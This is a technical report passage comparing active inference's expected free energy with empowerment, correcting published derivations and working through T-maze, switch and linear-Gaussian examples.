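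The appendix's claim is true only under conditions much narrower than equal risk, and even then epistemic value is not the term that matches empowerment. Kiefer's derivation contains an error, and correcting it gives epistemic value a minus sign.

### The derivation

The appendix treats the agent's policy as a random variable. Friston and colleagues write this variable as Π, but here it is the action sequence A, and q(a) is the probability of policy a. The policy affects the observation only through the final state. Preferences are over states, so risk is also defined over states. The appendix leaves out model parameters for simplicity, so the claim does not cover parameter information gain.

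Expected free energy scores a single policy. To score a whole distribution over policies, the appendix uses the *generalized free energy*, which is the average expected free energy minus the entropy of the policies:

$$F = \sum_a q(a)\,G(a) - H(A), \qquad G(a) = D_{KL}\big[q(S|a)\,\|\,p^*(S)\big] + H(O|S,a)$$

Without the entropy term, an agent minimizing F would always choose the policy with the lowest G. With it, the best q(a) is proportional to 2^(−G(a)), so a policy whose G is one bit higher gets half the probability. If R is the average risk, then F = R + H(O|S) − H(A). Three steps lead from this to empowerment.

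1. Multiply the ambiguity H(O|S) by a weight β. Ordinary expected free energy has β = 1.
2. Set β = H(A|S)/H(O|S). The numerator is the uncertainty about which policy led to a given state. The weighted ambiguity βH(O|S) is then equal to H(A|S).
3. Use the identity H(A) − H(A|S) = I(A;S) to obtain

$$F_\beta = R - I(A;S).$$

Friston and colleagues call I(A;S) empowerment. Strictly, it is the action information for the distribution q(a), and empowerment is its maximum over q(a). But if every policy has the same risk, R doesn't depend on q(a), so the distribution that minimizes F_β also maximizes I(A;S), which then equals action-to-state empowerment.

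The ratio in step 2 comes from the appendix's *steady state* assumption, which is that a system's final states, averaged over policies, follow the preferred distribution wherever the system started. If β is zero, the policy the system followed can be inferred from its final state, whereas if β is positive, several policies can lead to the same state. Friston and colleagues consider systems with positive β more typical of mice and people, since you can't tell how someone got somewhere just from knowing where they are.

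### The same information inside the risk

The algebra in step 3 is correct, but R contains the action information too. Let q(S) be the distribution of states averaged over policies. Then

$$R = I(A;S) + D_{KL}\big[q(S)\,\|\,p^*(S)\big].$$

A policy's risk has two parts: how much its results differ from those of the other policies, and how much the results of all the policies together differ from what the agent prefers. Substituting these parts for the risk in F_β cancels the action information and leaves only the divergence between q(S) and p\*(S). The appendix doesn't make this substitution, but a figure caption there notes that at steady state the risk becomes the mutual information between policies and hidden states.

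The cancellation does not refute the claim. If every policy has the same risk r, then r is the sum of the action information and the remaining divergence, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. An agent that reduces the divergence to match its preferences therefore increases its influence as a side effect.

At an exact steady state, the divergence is zero, so the common risk r equals I(A;S). This is also the empowerment, because each policy's risk is now the number d from the Blahut–Arimoto procedure, which reaches the maximum when d is the same for all actions. The special-case claim therefore holds if all policies are equally risky and the average result matches the agent's preferences exactly.

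By contrast, another result in the appendix gives a lower bound on free energy that includes I(A;O), the information between policies and observations, as a penalty. Friston and colleagues conclude that minimizing the bound makes policies and outcomes independent, which would mean the agent has no influence over observations. This isn't always true. For the labeled switch, if the agent likes on and off equally, choosing each position with equal probability minimizes F, and the lamp still depends entirely on the switch.

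Equal risk is also different from having no preferences. Suppose the agent likes all N states equally and observes them perfectly. The risk of a policy is then log₂ N − H(S|a), which is lower for policies with unpredictable results, and the free energy becomes

$$F = \log_2 N - H(A) - H(S|A).$$

Minimizing this maximizes the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the resulting states. This sum is the reward of the maximum occupancy principle with both weights set to 1. So an active inference agent with a policy-entropy term and no preferences seeks variety, whether or not it controls that variety. This fits Kiefer's view that active inference, broadly understood, differs from maximum occupancy mainly in its explicit constraints from the agent's model.

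### Two buttons and one bell

An agent wants a bell to ring and can press a left or a right button, either of which rings it. Both policies have zero risk because the bell is certain to ring, and zero ambiguity because the agent hears it clearly. If the agent always presses the left button, the free energy F is zero. If it presses each button half the time, the policy entropy is 1 bit and F drops to −1 bit. The agent has no influence over the bell in either case, since the bell rings whichever button the agent presses. So even when policies have equal risk, lower free energy does not always mean more empowerment.

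The appendix's assumptions exclude this case, though the sentence that states the claim doesn't mention them. For the even mixture, H(A|S) is 1 bit and H(O|S) is zero, so β would be one divided by zero. The appendix also assumes that 2 to the power of minus the ambiguity is a probability distribution over policies, but here it equals 1 for each button. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 would add the same constant to F for every mixture, so F would still drop by one bit as the agent began to vary its presses.

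The case meets the assumptions if the bell is so faint that the agent hears it only half the time. The ambiguity is then 1 bit and β is 1, as in ordinary expected free energy. The bell always rings, as the agent prefers, so the system is at steady state. F and the empowerment are both zero. The formula F_β = R − I(A;S) now gives the right answer, but only because the noise in the agent's hearing happens to match the redundancy of its buttons, and nothing in the definition of empowerment relates the two.

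The labeled switch also has a free energy of zero if the agent likes on and off equally and chooses each position half the time, but its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent comparing the two situations by free energy would have no reason to prefer the switch to the faint bell, whereas empowerment was designed for such comparisons.

Even within a single situation, minimizing ordinary free energy need not find the distribution with the most influence. We can see this by adding a third button, so that the left and middle buttons ring a high chime and the right button rings a low one. The agent likes both chimes equally, which gives every button a risk of 1 bit. It mistakes one chime for the other about 17 times in 100, so the ambiguity is 0.667 bits whichever button it presses. Since all three policies have the same G, pressing each button a third of the time minimizes the free energy and gives an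 action information of 0.918 bits. Pressing the right button half the time and the others a quarter of the time each would give 1 bit, but also a higher free energy.

| World and mixture | Risk | Ambiguity | Policy entropy | Free energy | Action information I(A;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear bell, always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One clear bell, both buttons equally | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
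| One faint bell, both buttons equally | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeled switch, both positions equally | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two chimes, three buttons equally | 1 | 0.667 | 1.585 | 0.082 | 0.918 |
| Two chimes, right button half the time | 1 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.167 | 1 |

For the equal mixture of three buttons, the weight β is 1, so all three steps of the derivation hold and F equals R − I(A;S). For the other mixture, β would have to be 0.75. The derivation therefore needs a different weight for each mixture it compares, but an agent that minimizes ordinary expected free energy keeps the weight at 1. The equal mixture is also not at steady state, because the high chime sounds two-thirds of the time and the agent would prefer half.

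### When free energy does measure influence

For ordinary free energy with β = 1, the exact condition can be read from the equation

$$F + I(A;S) = \sum_a q(a)\,G(a) - H(A|S).$$

A decrease in free energy equals the gain in action information for every mixture of policies only if the right-hand side is constant. When the agent always follows one policy, H(A|S) is zero and the right-hand side is that policy's G, so all policies must have the same G. H(A|S) must then be zero for every mixture, which means that no two policies can ever lead to the same state. The labeled switch meets both requirements. With N such policies, the agent minimizes F by choosing each with equal probability, and the action information is then log₂ N bits, which is the empowerment.

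The same mixture can also be optimal for both objectives under weaker conditions. For example, if a switch works nine times in ten in either position, an even mixture is optimal for both because of the symmetry, but the free energy no longer measures influence.

Even when the strict condition holds, empowerment matches *policy entropy*, and the labeled switch has no epistemic value. The agents would also behave differently. One that minimizes F draws its actions from the even mixture, so it flips the switch at random, whereas an empowerment agent uses the mixture only to score its situation. The simulations in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* likewise give the empowerment agent a deterministic policy, while the active inference agent's randomness depends on a temperature setting, tested at six values.

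### Kiefer's argument from empowerment

Kiefer sets out to rewrite the information between policies and observations as a kind of free energy. The argument begins with an equation that, in the present notation, reads

$$I(A;O) = H(A) - H(O|A). \quad\text{(incorrect)}$$

This equation is not an identity. The correct forms are H(O) − H(O|A) and H(A) − H(A|O), both of which Kiefer lists earlier in the third version of the preprint. That version still includes the incorrect equation, as does Kiefer's peer-reviewed article in the journal *Entropy*.

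The incorrect expression differs from the mutual information by H(A) − H(O), so it is correct only when actions and observations have the same entropy. For an agent that presses two buttons equally often, both of which ring the same clear bell, it gives 1 bit instead of zero. For an agent that always looks at the weather gauge, it gives −1 bit, although mutual information cannot be negative.

The derivation then replaces H(O|A) by H(O|S) + H(S|A). This is the joint entropy of the state and the observation once the action is known, and it is too large by H(S|O,A), the uncertainty about the state that remains after the observation. The step is valid only when the agent can always work out the state from its action and its observation. Finally, Kiefer combines H(A) − H(S|A) into I(A;S), which repeats the first mistake with states in place of observations. The result is that maximizing I(A;O)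 amounts to minimizing

$$H(O|S) - I(A;S). \quad\text{(Kiefer's result)}$$

Kiefer reads this as a drive for both epistemic value, because it favors low ambiguity, and control, because it favors a high I(A;S). The paper calls I(A;S), which is the action information over states, "state information gain", but this report uses that name for I(S;O|a). But low ambiguity by itself isn't epistemic value, as the closed box example showed.

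Kiefer's result also fails in simple cases. For example, a screen next to the labeled switch's lamp could show one random bit of static. If the state is only whether the lamp is lit, the static adds 1 bit of ambiguity. I(A;O) is still 1 bit, because the agent can see the lamp as well as before. But I(A;S) is also 1 bit, so the formula implies that I(A;O) is zero. Ambiguity reduces influence over observations only if it makes the effects of different actions harder to tell apart.

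A correct equation of the same kind is

$$I(A;O) = I(A;S) - I(A;S|O).$$

The subtracted term is the part of the action's effect on the state that the observation doesn't show. Kiefer's interpretation is therefore partly right. An agent that maximizes empowerment over observations will seek control over the world and try to keep the results visible. It has a reason to clean a dirty window in front of the lamp, but under this equation it has no reason to investigate things its actions don't affect.

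Kiefer doesn't claim that the complete objectives are the same. The *Entropy* article says that adding preferences to empowerment should produce significantly different behavior, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open.

### Epistemic value with a minus sign

The relation between the two information terms follows from the correct identity I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A). The action affects the observation only through the state, so it adds nothing about the observation once the state is known. The uncertainty that remains when only the action is known is therefore the ambiguity plus whatever the observation can still reveal about the state:

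$$H(O|A) = H(O|S) + I(S;O|A)$$

Substituting this gives

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O|S) - I(S;O|A).$$

The last term, which has a minus sign, is the state information gain averaged over policies. The two terms before it make up I(S;O), which is how much someone who didn't know the agent's action would learn about the state from the observation. I(S;O) is the sum of the action information and the average state information gain, as in the chain rule for an agent that already knows the parameters.

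If the variety of observations H(O) stays the same, lower ambiguity makes the total larger, so both quantities can be larger. But for a given total, one can increase only if the other decreases.

An example with a labeled switch that may be unreliable and a lamp that the agent may misread shows both effects. The agent uses both switch positions equally often. By symmetry, this maximizes the action information, so the influence in the table is also the empowerment over observations.

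| How often the lamp obeys the switch | How often the agent misreads the lamp | Ambiguity | Total I(S;O) | Influence I(A;O) | State information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | Never | 0 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| Half the time | Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always | 1 time in 10 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | 1 time in 10 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
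| Half the time | 1 time in 10 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

Misreading the lamp reduces the total from 1 bit to 0.531 bits and never increases influence or state information gain. Making the switch less reliable doesn't change the total, but it lowers influence and raises state information gain by the same amount. An agent that maximized epistemic value would therefore choose the least reliable switch, while one that maximized empowerment would choose the most reliable.

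### Which mutual information is equal to which?

If each action fixes the state, the agent learns nothing more about the state from the observation, so I(S;O|A) is zero and the total I(S;O) equals the action information I(A;O). This may be why the two theories look so similar. Kiefer notes that expected free energy without preferences favors high mutual information between states and observations, then argues that the agent in effect chooses states by choosing actions, so it also maximizes the information between actions and observations.

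The meaning of the mutual information changes partway through the argument. In expected free energy, the agent evaluates one policy at a time, so the epistemic value is I(S;O|a). The total I(S;O) mixes the states from all policies before measuring how much an observation reveals about the state. For the reliable switch, the total is 1 bit, but I(S;O|a) is zero for both positions. The condition that makes the total equal to action information also makes the epistemic value zero.

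The average state information gain and the action information can still be equal. By the equation above, each is then half of I(S;O). For a clearly visible lamp that responds correctly to its switch 89 times in 100, both are very close to half a bit. With a less reliable switch, the state information gain is the larger of the two, and with a more reliable one, the action information is larger. Both are also zero whenever the observation is unrelated to the state.

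Action information, I(A;O), is an information gain about the action. Someone in the next room who sees the lamp come on can infer the position of a reliable switch, and gains 1 bit if both positions were equally likely. I(A;O) is the average divergence between such an observer's beliefs about the action before and after the observation. An agent that has just moved the switch already knows which way it moved it, so the lamp gives it no information about its action. I(A;O) is therefore not the agent's own epistemic value, even though active inference treats the agent's policy as something to infer. If the agent did count its policy among the things it didn't know, its joint information gain about policy and state would be I(S;O), the sum of influence and learning.

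## The T-maze: does visiting the cue increase control?

Even if empowerment isn't a special case of active inference, the two might still be related, since an agent that knows more can usually do more. Wilson and colleagues, including Friston and Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment, argue for this weaker connection. Their main hypothesis is that exploration increases empowerment, and they conclude that an agent that minimizes free energy doesn't need empowerment as a separate objective. Their evidence is a worked example in a small maze. The hypothesis holds in a restricted form, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

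### A rat, two arms and a cue

Researchers first used the T-maze in active inference in 2015, and Friston and colleagues used the same setup in their 2016 paper on learning. A simulated rat starts in the center. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat has two moves. Each can take it to any of the four locations, except that it can't leave the left or right arm once it has entered. The best plan is therefore to read the cue and then go to the arm it indicates. The model has eight hidden states (four locations times two places for the reward) and seven observations, one in the center and two in each of the three arms. The correct arm delivers the reward 98 percent of the time, and the wrong arm 2 percent.

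The utility of a reward is 3 and that of a missing reward is −3. A rat that doesn't know where the reward is has an even chance of either in an arm, so the expected utility of entering one is zero, the same as for the center and the cue. The information about the reward's location differs:

| First move | Expected utility | Information about the reward's location, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the center | 0 | 0 |
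| Cue | 0 | 1 |
| Left or right arm | 0 | 0.859 |

The figure for the arms is 1 minus 0.141, where 0.141 is the entropy of an event with a probability of 2 percent. An arm is almost as informative as the cue, because a rat that finds a reward there can be nearly certain that it chose the correct side.

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) tests three agents over 50 trials of this maze, with utilities of 6 and −6. One agent minimized expected free energy, one maximized only information gain, and one maximized only expected utility. The cheese reward was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials, but none of the agents could learn from one trial to the next.

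The agent that minimized expected free energy always went to the cue and then to the cheese. The information-gain agent also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the center, since it had nothing left to find out. The utility agent was equally likely to start by staying in the center or visiting the cue. If it had read the cue, it then went to an arm, but if it had stayed in the center, it might go anywhere next.

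Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize expected utility fail to use informative cues. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes a different failure, in which a purely goal-directed agent goes straight to an arm. According to *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, agents with no notion of their own uncertainty would also do this and would miss the reward half the time. The utilities in the table make all first moves equally good, so they don't explain why an agent would go straight to an arm, or why the utility agent of Sajid and colleagues never entered one on its first move.

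The agent is indifferent because it evaluates only fixed sequences of actions, such as "cue, then left", and before it reads the cue, the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. If it could evaluate the plan "read the cue, then go where it points", it would expect a utility of 0.98 · 6 − 0.02 · 6 = 5.76 and would visit the cue for the sake of the cheese alone. The simulations therefore show what information gain does for an agent that can't plan to react to what it sees, and they aren't evidence against utility maximization in general.

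In the 2016 simulations, the rat could also learn where the reward tended to be. It read the cue in the first 20 of 32 trials, then began to go straight to the reward, which had stayed in the same place since the first few trials. Real rodents seem to do something similar. In experiments, they mentally explore the paths of a T-maze only in the first few trials, then behave more habitually. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* reproduces this finding.

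### Three actions and four observations

Wilson and colleagues reduce the maze to three actions (left, right and cue) and four observations (cheese, a shock, and signs reading "left" and "right"). One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, with equal probability either way, and there is no noise. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't value the cue for the cheese it will find later. Empowerment here is subjective, and its outcome is the next observation. These are the agent's predictions:

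| Action | Before reading the cue | After the cue reads "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Cheese or shock, ½ each | Shock |
| Right | Cheese or shock, ½ each | Cheese |
| Cue | "Left" or "right", ½ each | "Right" |

Before the agent reads the cue, going left and going right have the same predicted results, so they count as one action. If the agent visits the cue half the time and the arms the other half, each of the four observations has probability ¼, and the observation's entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the action leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the observation, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No other mixture gives more, because an observation reveals only whether the agent went to the cue or to an arm.

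After the cue, the three actions lead to three different observations, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. In an arm, every action produces the same observation as before, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Visiting the cue gives an information gain of 1 bit, because the agent goes from an even belief about where the cheese is to certainty.

All four numbers are correct for this model. Wilson and colleagues propose empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems, and they treat 0, 1 and 1.585 bits as low, intermediate and high agency. They state as a general hypothesis that exploration raises empowerment, but they test it only in this maze, with beliefs they set by hand.

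### An arm also reveals where the cheese is

According to Wilson and colleagues, only the cue provides information, and the two arms provide none. On that description, the informative action increases empowerment by 0.585 bits and the uninformative ones reduce it to zero, which makes the example look cleaner than it is.

The zero for the arms comes from their shared hidden state, which produces cheese or a shock at random at every step. But in the maze as described, an agent that finds cheese in an arm will keep seeing cheese there, not a mixture of cheese and shocks. Representing the trap correctly takes at least two states, one for an arm with cheese and one for an arm with a shock, and the agent then learns which one it is in. Wilson and colleagues justify the separate states for the cue by noting that what the agent sees there is correlated with what it will see next, which is also true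 of what it sees in an arm.

If the hidden variable is the location of the cheese, as in the original maze, entering an arm provides 1 bit of information, as much as the cue does. Sajid and colleagues also mention that collecting the reward has epistemic value. So the two actions provide the same information, but visiting the cue increases empowerment while entering an arm eliminates it.

Covering the cue shows how much the information itself contributes. An agent that visits the covered cue learns nothing, and its empowerment remains 1 bit. With the cue uncovered, its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits, so the whole increase is due to the information. In an arm, the information adds no empowerment. A blindfolded agent that enters an arm has no influence over what it will see when the blindfold comes off, and an agent that can see has no influence over what it will see either. Both lose 1 bit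 of empowerment by entering.

This correction also affects which action the agent chooses. With one-step planning, no noise, and equal and opposite utilities for cheese and shocks, all three actions now have the same expected free energy, so the agent has no reason to prefer the cue to an arm that might deliver a shock. In the original maze, the cue has an advantage of 0.141 bits, but only because the arms are slightly unreliable. Preferences can also break the tie. The *T-Maze Demo* in the current version of the pymdp software library uses utilities of 2 for cheese and −3 for a shock. An unexplored arm then has an expected utility of −0.5, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it regardless of information.

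### The same maze with other observations

Wilson and colleagues built their small maze because the effect disappears in the older pymdp version, which Heins presents in *Active Inference Demo* and which has 24 combinations of observations. Empowerment in that version is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the most that four actions allow, both before and after the agent reads the cue. The same is true of the original maze, which has seven observations, because finding a reward on the left and finding one on the right are different observations.

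Another variant comes from *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023). It has four observations, two for the cue and two for the presence or absence of a reward. In the center, the agent sees a cue signal that is random, and in the cue location it sees the correct one. Before the agent knows anything, empowerment is 1 bit, as in the reduced maze of Wilson and colleagues. To calculate it afterwards, we can use a rule for two groups of actions that never lead to the same observation. If the groups have capacities C₁ and C₂ on their own, together they have

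$$C = \log_2\!\big(2^{C_1} + 2^{C_2}\big).$$

Once the agent knows where the reward is, choosing between two fully reliable arms has a capacity of 1 bit. Choosing between the center and the cue has a capacity of 0.322 bits, because one produces a random signal and the other a known one, as with the stiff latch. The four options together have a capacity of log₂(2 + 1.25) = 1.700 bits.

The T-maze in the current version of pymdp has five locations, and at each step the agent can only stay or move to a neighboring one. From the start, it can stay, move to the cue location, or move to the junction between the arms. The cue location is a dead end, so from there the agent can only stay or go back. Visiting the cue still provides 1 bit of information, but one-step empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1 bit.

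| Version | At the start | After reading the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, four observations | 1 | 1.585 | +0.585 |
| *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II*, reliable arms | 1 | 1.700 | +0.700 |
| Original maze, seven observations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Older pymdp version, 24 combinations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Older pymdp version, reward signal only | 1 | 1.492 | +0.492 |
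| Current pymdp version | 1.585 | 1 | −0.585 |

All figures are empowerment in bits over the next observation. They are hard to read as levels of agency. The same rat would have intermediate agency in one version and, before it had learned anything, the highest possible agency in another, only because the modeler let it see where it was.

The row for the reward signal alone uses Wilson and colleagues' remedy of leaving out observations that the agent has no preferences about. Before visiting the cue, the agent can choose only between no outcome and a gamble, so empowerment is 1 bit. Afterwards, it can choose between no outcome, a 98 percent chance of a reward and a 98 percent chance of a loss, so empowerment is 1.492 bits. The remedy therefore restores the increase in empowerment from visiting the cue. But if information gain is restricted in the same way, an agent that plans one step ahead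 would expect 0.859 bits from either arm and nothing from the cue, so curiosity would lead it into the trap.

Wilson and colleagues also make the reverse claim, that an agent needs empowerment to gain information. The maze in *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* contains a counterexample. An agent that could only choose between the center and the cue location would expect to observe "left" or "right" with equal probability in both places. Its empowerment over the next observation would be zero, yet it would learn where the reward is only if it chose the cue location. Two actions with the same predicted observations can therefore differ in how informative those observations are, although Wilson and colleagues assume that they are "effectively the same action". An agent with no choice of action can also gain information, for example by watching a lamp that someone else controls.

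### Why information can't lower empowerment on average

The increase in the reduced maze is an instance of the rule that context-free empowerment is never higher than context-dependent empowerment. Let K be something the agent might learn, such as the location of the cheese, and let W_k be the table of probabilities p(o|a) that applies if K has the value k. Before learning K, the agent has to use the average of these tables. Then

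$$C\Big(\sum_k p(k)\,W_k\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k p(k)\,C(W_k).$$

The left-hand side is the agent's subjective empowerment before it learns K, and the right-hand side is the average of what that empowerment will be afterwards. Mathematicians call a function with this property *convex*. The proof has two steps.

1. Take the distribution over actions that is best for the averaged table and keep it fixed. For a fixed distribution over inputs, mutual information is convex in the table, a textbook theorem that *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* (2019) uses as a lemma. The mutual information for the averaged table is therefore no higher than the average mutual information for the separate tables.
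2. Now let the agent choose the best distribution for each table separately. This can only raise the mutual information further, because each capacity is a maximum.

In the maze, learning where the cheese is and then changing the mixture of actions both increase control. Suppose the agent visits the cue half the time and each arm a quarter of the time, which is one of the best mixtures before it knows where the cheese is. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If the agent learns the location and keeps the same mixture, this rises to 1.5 bits, because whether it sees cheese now also reveals which arm it entered. Choosing each action a third of the time adds the remaining 0.085 bits.

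The increase in the first step is I(A;K|O), the additional information K provides about the action to someone who has already seen the observation. When this is zero and the same mixture is best in every case, learning K doesn't change empowerment. This happens with the weather gauge, where the weather doesn't affect what the agent can choose to see. Learning K may not increase empowerment even when K affects the results of the agent's actions. In the maze with seven observations, the location of the reward changes what the agent will see in each arm, but every observation already reveals which action led to it, so I(A;K|O) is zero.

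The result also covers continuous actions. *Sharp moment-entropy inequalities and capacity bounds for log-concave distributions* (2018) proves that the capacity of a channel that adds noise to a signal is a convex function of the noise distribution, if the limits on the signal stay the same. An agent that learns more about the noise will therefore, on average, expect at least as much influence as before.

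When the information is unreliable, K is the signal the agent receives, and W_k is its updated table after that signal. Suppose the cue in the reduced maze is sometimes wrong, and let g be its information gain. After the agent reads the cue, its choice between the arms has a capacity of g bits, and the rule for separate groups gives an empowerment of log₂(1 + 2^g).

| How often the cue is right | Information gain | Empowerment afterwards | Increase |
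|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 times in 4 | 0.189 | 1.097 | 0.097 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.531 | 1.290 | 0.290 |
| Always | 1 | 1.585 | 0.585 |

In the T-maze, each bit of information adds about half a bit of empowerment, and slightly more when the cue is reliable. With the unlabeled switch, each bit added exactly one bit. The gain can also be much larger. For example, an agent might have two keyboards with 63 keys each, only one of which is plugged in, and be able to press a single key. If it doesn't know which keyboard works, any key it presses has a half chance of producing nothing, and its empowerment is just under 3 bits. Once it knows, it can produce any of 63 characters or leave the screen blank, so it has 64 possible outcomes and 6 bits of empowerment. One bit of information has added just over 3 bits of empowerment. Epistemic value therefore can't replace the expected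 increase in empowerment, even where both are positive, because an agent maximizing epistemic value might prefer a large amount of useless information to a small amount that would give it control.

### Bad news, old options and false beliefs

The inequality holds on average, so a particular discovery can still reduce empowerment. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that a lever is connected to a lamp. In the averaged table, pulling the lever lights the lamp half the time and not pulling never does, so subjective empowerment is 0.322 bits, as for the stiff latch. Empowerment rises to 1 bit if the agent finds that the lever is connected and falls to zero if the lever turns out to be disconnected, which averages to 0.5 bits. Exploring is worthwhile by this measure, but half the time it leaves the agent with less empowerment than it thought it had.

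Objective empowerment doesn't change in either case, since the lever was connected or disconnected all along. The same applies to the maze. Wilson and colleagues say that subjective and objective empowerment coincide in their example because they gave the agent the true probabilities. But these probabilities average over both possible locations of the cheese, and in each trial the cheese is already in one of the arms. If the table uses the cheese's actual location, going left, going right and visiting the cue have three different results from the start, so objective empowerment in this sense is 1.585 bits both before and after the agent reads the cue.

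The increase is still meaningful. Klyubin and colleagues say that empowerment quantifies the options "available and visible" to an organism, and the cue makes visible a choice that was already available. An agent that had to get cheese with its next move would succeed half the time before visiting the cue and every time afterwards.

But subjective empowerment doesn't measure that success, because false beliefs can inflate it, as they did for the crane operator with the cut cable. Suppose the sign in the cue location is random but the agent trusts it completely. After reading it, the agent will calculate an empowerment of 1.585 bits, as if the sign were reliable, but it will still find the cheese only half the time. A researcher who saw only the agent's subjective empowerment couldn't tell whether the agent had learned something or been fooled.

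The increase also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it considers two moves, counts only the final observation, and can choose its second move after seeing the result of the first. It can then guarantee that it ends with cheese (by reading the cue and following it), with a shock (by reading the cue and doing the opposite), or at the cue. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 bits before it moves and still log₂ 3 bits after one visit to the cue, so the visit doesn't increase it. An agent that had to fix both moves in advance would start with 1 bit, and the visit would give it the full increase.

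The closed-loop measure in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* counts the whole sequence of outcomes. It gives the agent 2 bits at the start and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits after the cue, so the visit adds 0.32 bits. The starting value already includes much of the influence the agent gains from the cue, because the agent can plan to use what it will learn.

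### Does minimizing free energy make empowerment redundant?

Wilson and colleagues argue that adding empowerment as an objective is unnecessary, because minimizing free energy already leads to accurate beliefs and to actions that preserve the ability to form them. The first move in their maze seems to support this, since both kinds of agent go to the cue.

However, the cue is the only place in the reduced maze that isn't a trap, so an empowerment agent would go there even if it couldn't read the cue, because 1 bit is better than zero. To separate the value of reading the cue from the value of avoiding the traps, we could add a fourth action, waiting in the center, which always leads to the observation "nothing". Empowerment at the start is then log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. It stays at that level if the agent waits and rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the agent reads the cue. An agent that anticipates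 this increase will prefer the cue. But an agent that uses the rule from Biehl and colleagues, which averages over what it might observe before calculating its later empowerment, will score both moves at 1.585 bits and have no preference, so explicitly maximizing empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore.

The agents act differently on the second move. The active inference agent prefers cheese and has learned which arm holds it, so it enters that arm, and its empowerment drops permanently from 1.585 bits to zero. An empowerment agent would never enter either arm and would keep returning to the cue, much like the information-gain agent of Sajid and colleagues, which stayed near the cue because it had nothing left to learn.

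Wilson and colleagues are aware of this drop. Besides potential empowerment, they define *actual* empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. They write that an active inference agent that loves cheese would always have zero actual empowerment, because it will always go to the cue and then into the trap. They use potential empowerment because they intend their hypothesis to be general. But potential empowerment also ends at zero once the agent is in the arm.

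A rat that only wants cheese loses nothing it values by entering an arm it can't leave, and an agent that refused to give up its options would go hungry. But the trap matters to anyone who wants an agent to keep its options open, because nothing in this agent's expected free energy counts against entering it. Once the agent knows where the cheese is, the epistemic term is zero for every move and the preference term favors the arm. To make the agent avoid places it can't leave, a designer would have to add that preference, lengthen its planning horizon in a world where mobility is useful later, or include empowerment as an objective.

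## Linear systems with Gaussian noise: both quantities in closed form

In the mazes, where the agent went affected both what it could learn and what it could control. Engineers often work with systems in which it affects neither. In a *linear-Gaussian* system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise that follows a bell curve:

$$S = M S_0 + B A + w, \qquad O = L S + v$$

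Here S₀ is the present state, and the matrices M, B and L describe how the state evolves, how the actions affect it and what the sensor measures. The disturbance w and the sensor error v are independent, with covariances W and V. The agent's belief about S₀ is also Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ₀.

The simplest example is a cart on a rail. A push of size a moves the cart by a units, a random jolt with variance 1 adds to or subtracts from that movement, and a sensor measures the cart's position with an error of variance 1. So M, B, L, W and V are all 1.

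### No push is more informative than another

For a given policy a, the agent predicts a state with mean Mμ + Ba and covariance

$$\Sigma = M\Sigma_0M^{\top} + W.$$

The action shifts the mean but doesn't appear in the covariance. Since the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its covariance, the action doesn't appear in the information gain either:

$$I(S;O\,|\,a) = H(O|a) - H(O|S,a) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det(L\Sigma L^{\top}+V)}{\det V}$$

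For the cart, this is ½ log₂(1 + Σ/V). If the agent's uncertainty about the present position has variance 1, then Σ = 2 and the gain is ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits, whether the agent pushes the cart by ten units or leaves it alone. If the agent knows the position exactly, the gain is 0.50 bits, and all of it is about the latest jolt.

Planning further ahead makes no difference, because each covariance depends only on the previous one and the fixed matrices. The agent could therefore calculate how much it will learn at every step before making its first push.

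Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, derived this result and checked it in a two-dimensional system. Increasing the mean of the control signal from 1 to 10 in each dimension left the information gain at 2 bits. A noisier control signal raised it to 2.32 bits, because the agent then had more of its own randomness to find out about. (The paper gives the variance of the noisier signal as 3, but the result corresponds to a variance of 2.)

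Koudahl and colleagues also considered the whole of expected free energy. With a linear sensor and fixed Gaussian noise, the ambiguity is the entropy of the sensor error, which no action can change. The agent can therefore minimize only the risk, an approach known as *KL control*. They conclude that these agents "do not exhibit epistemic drives under any circumstances".

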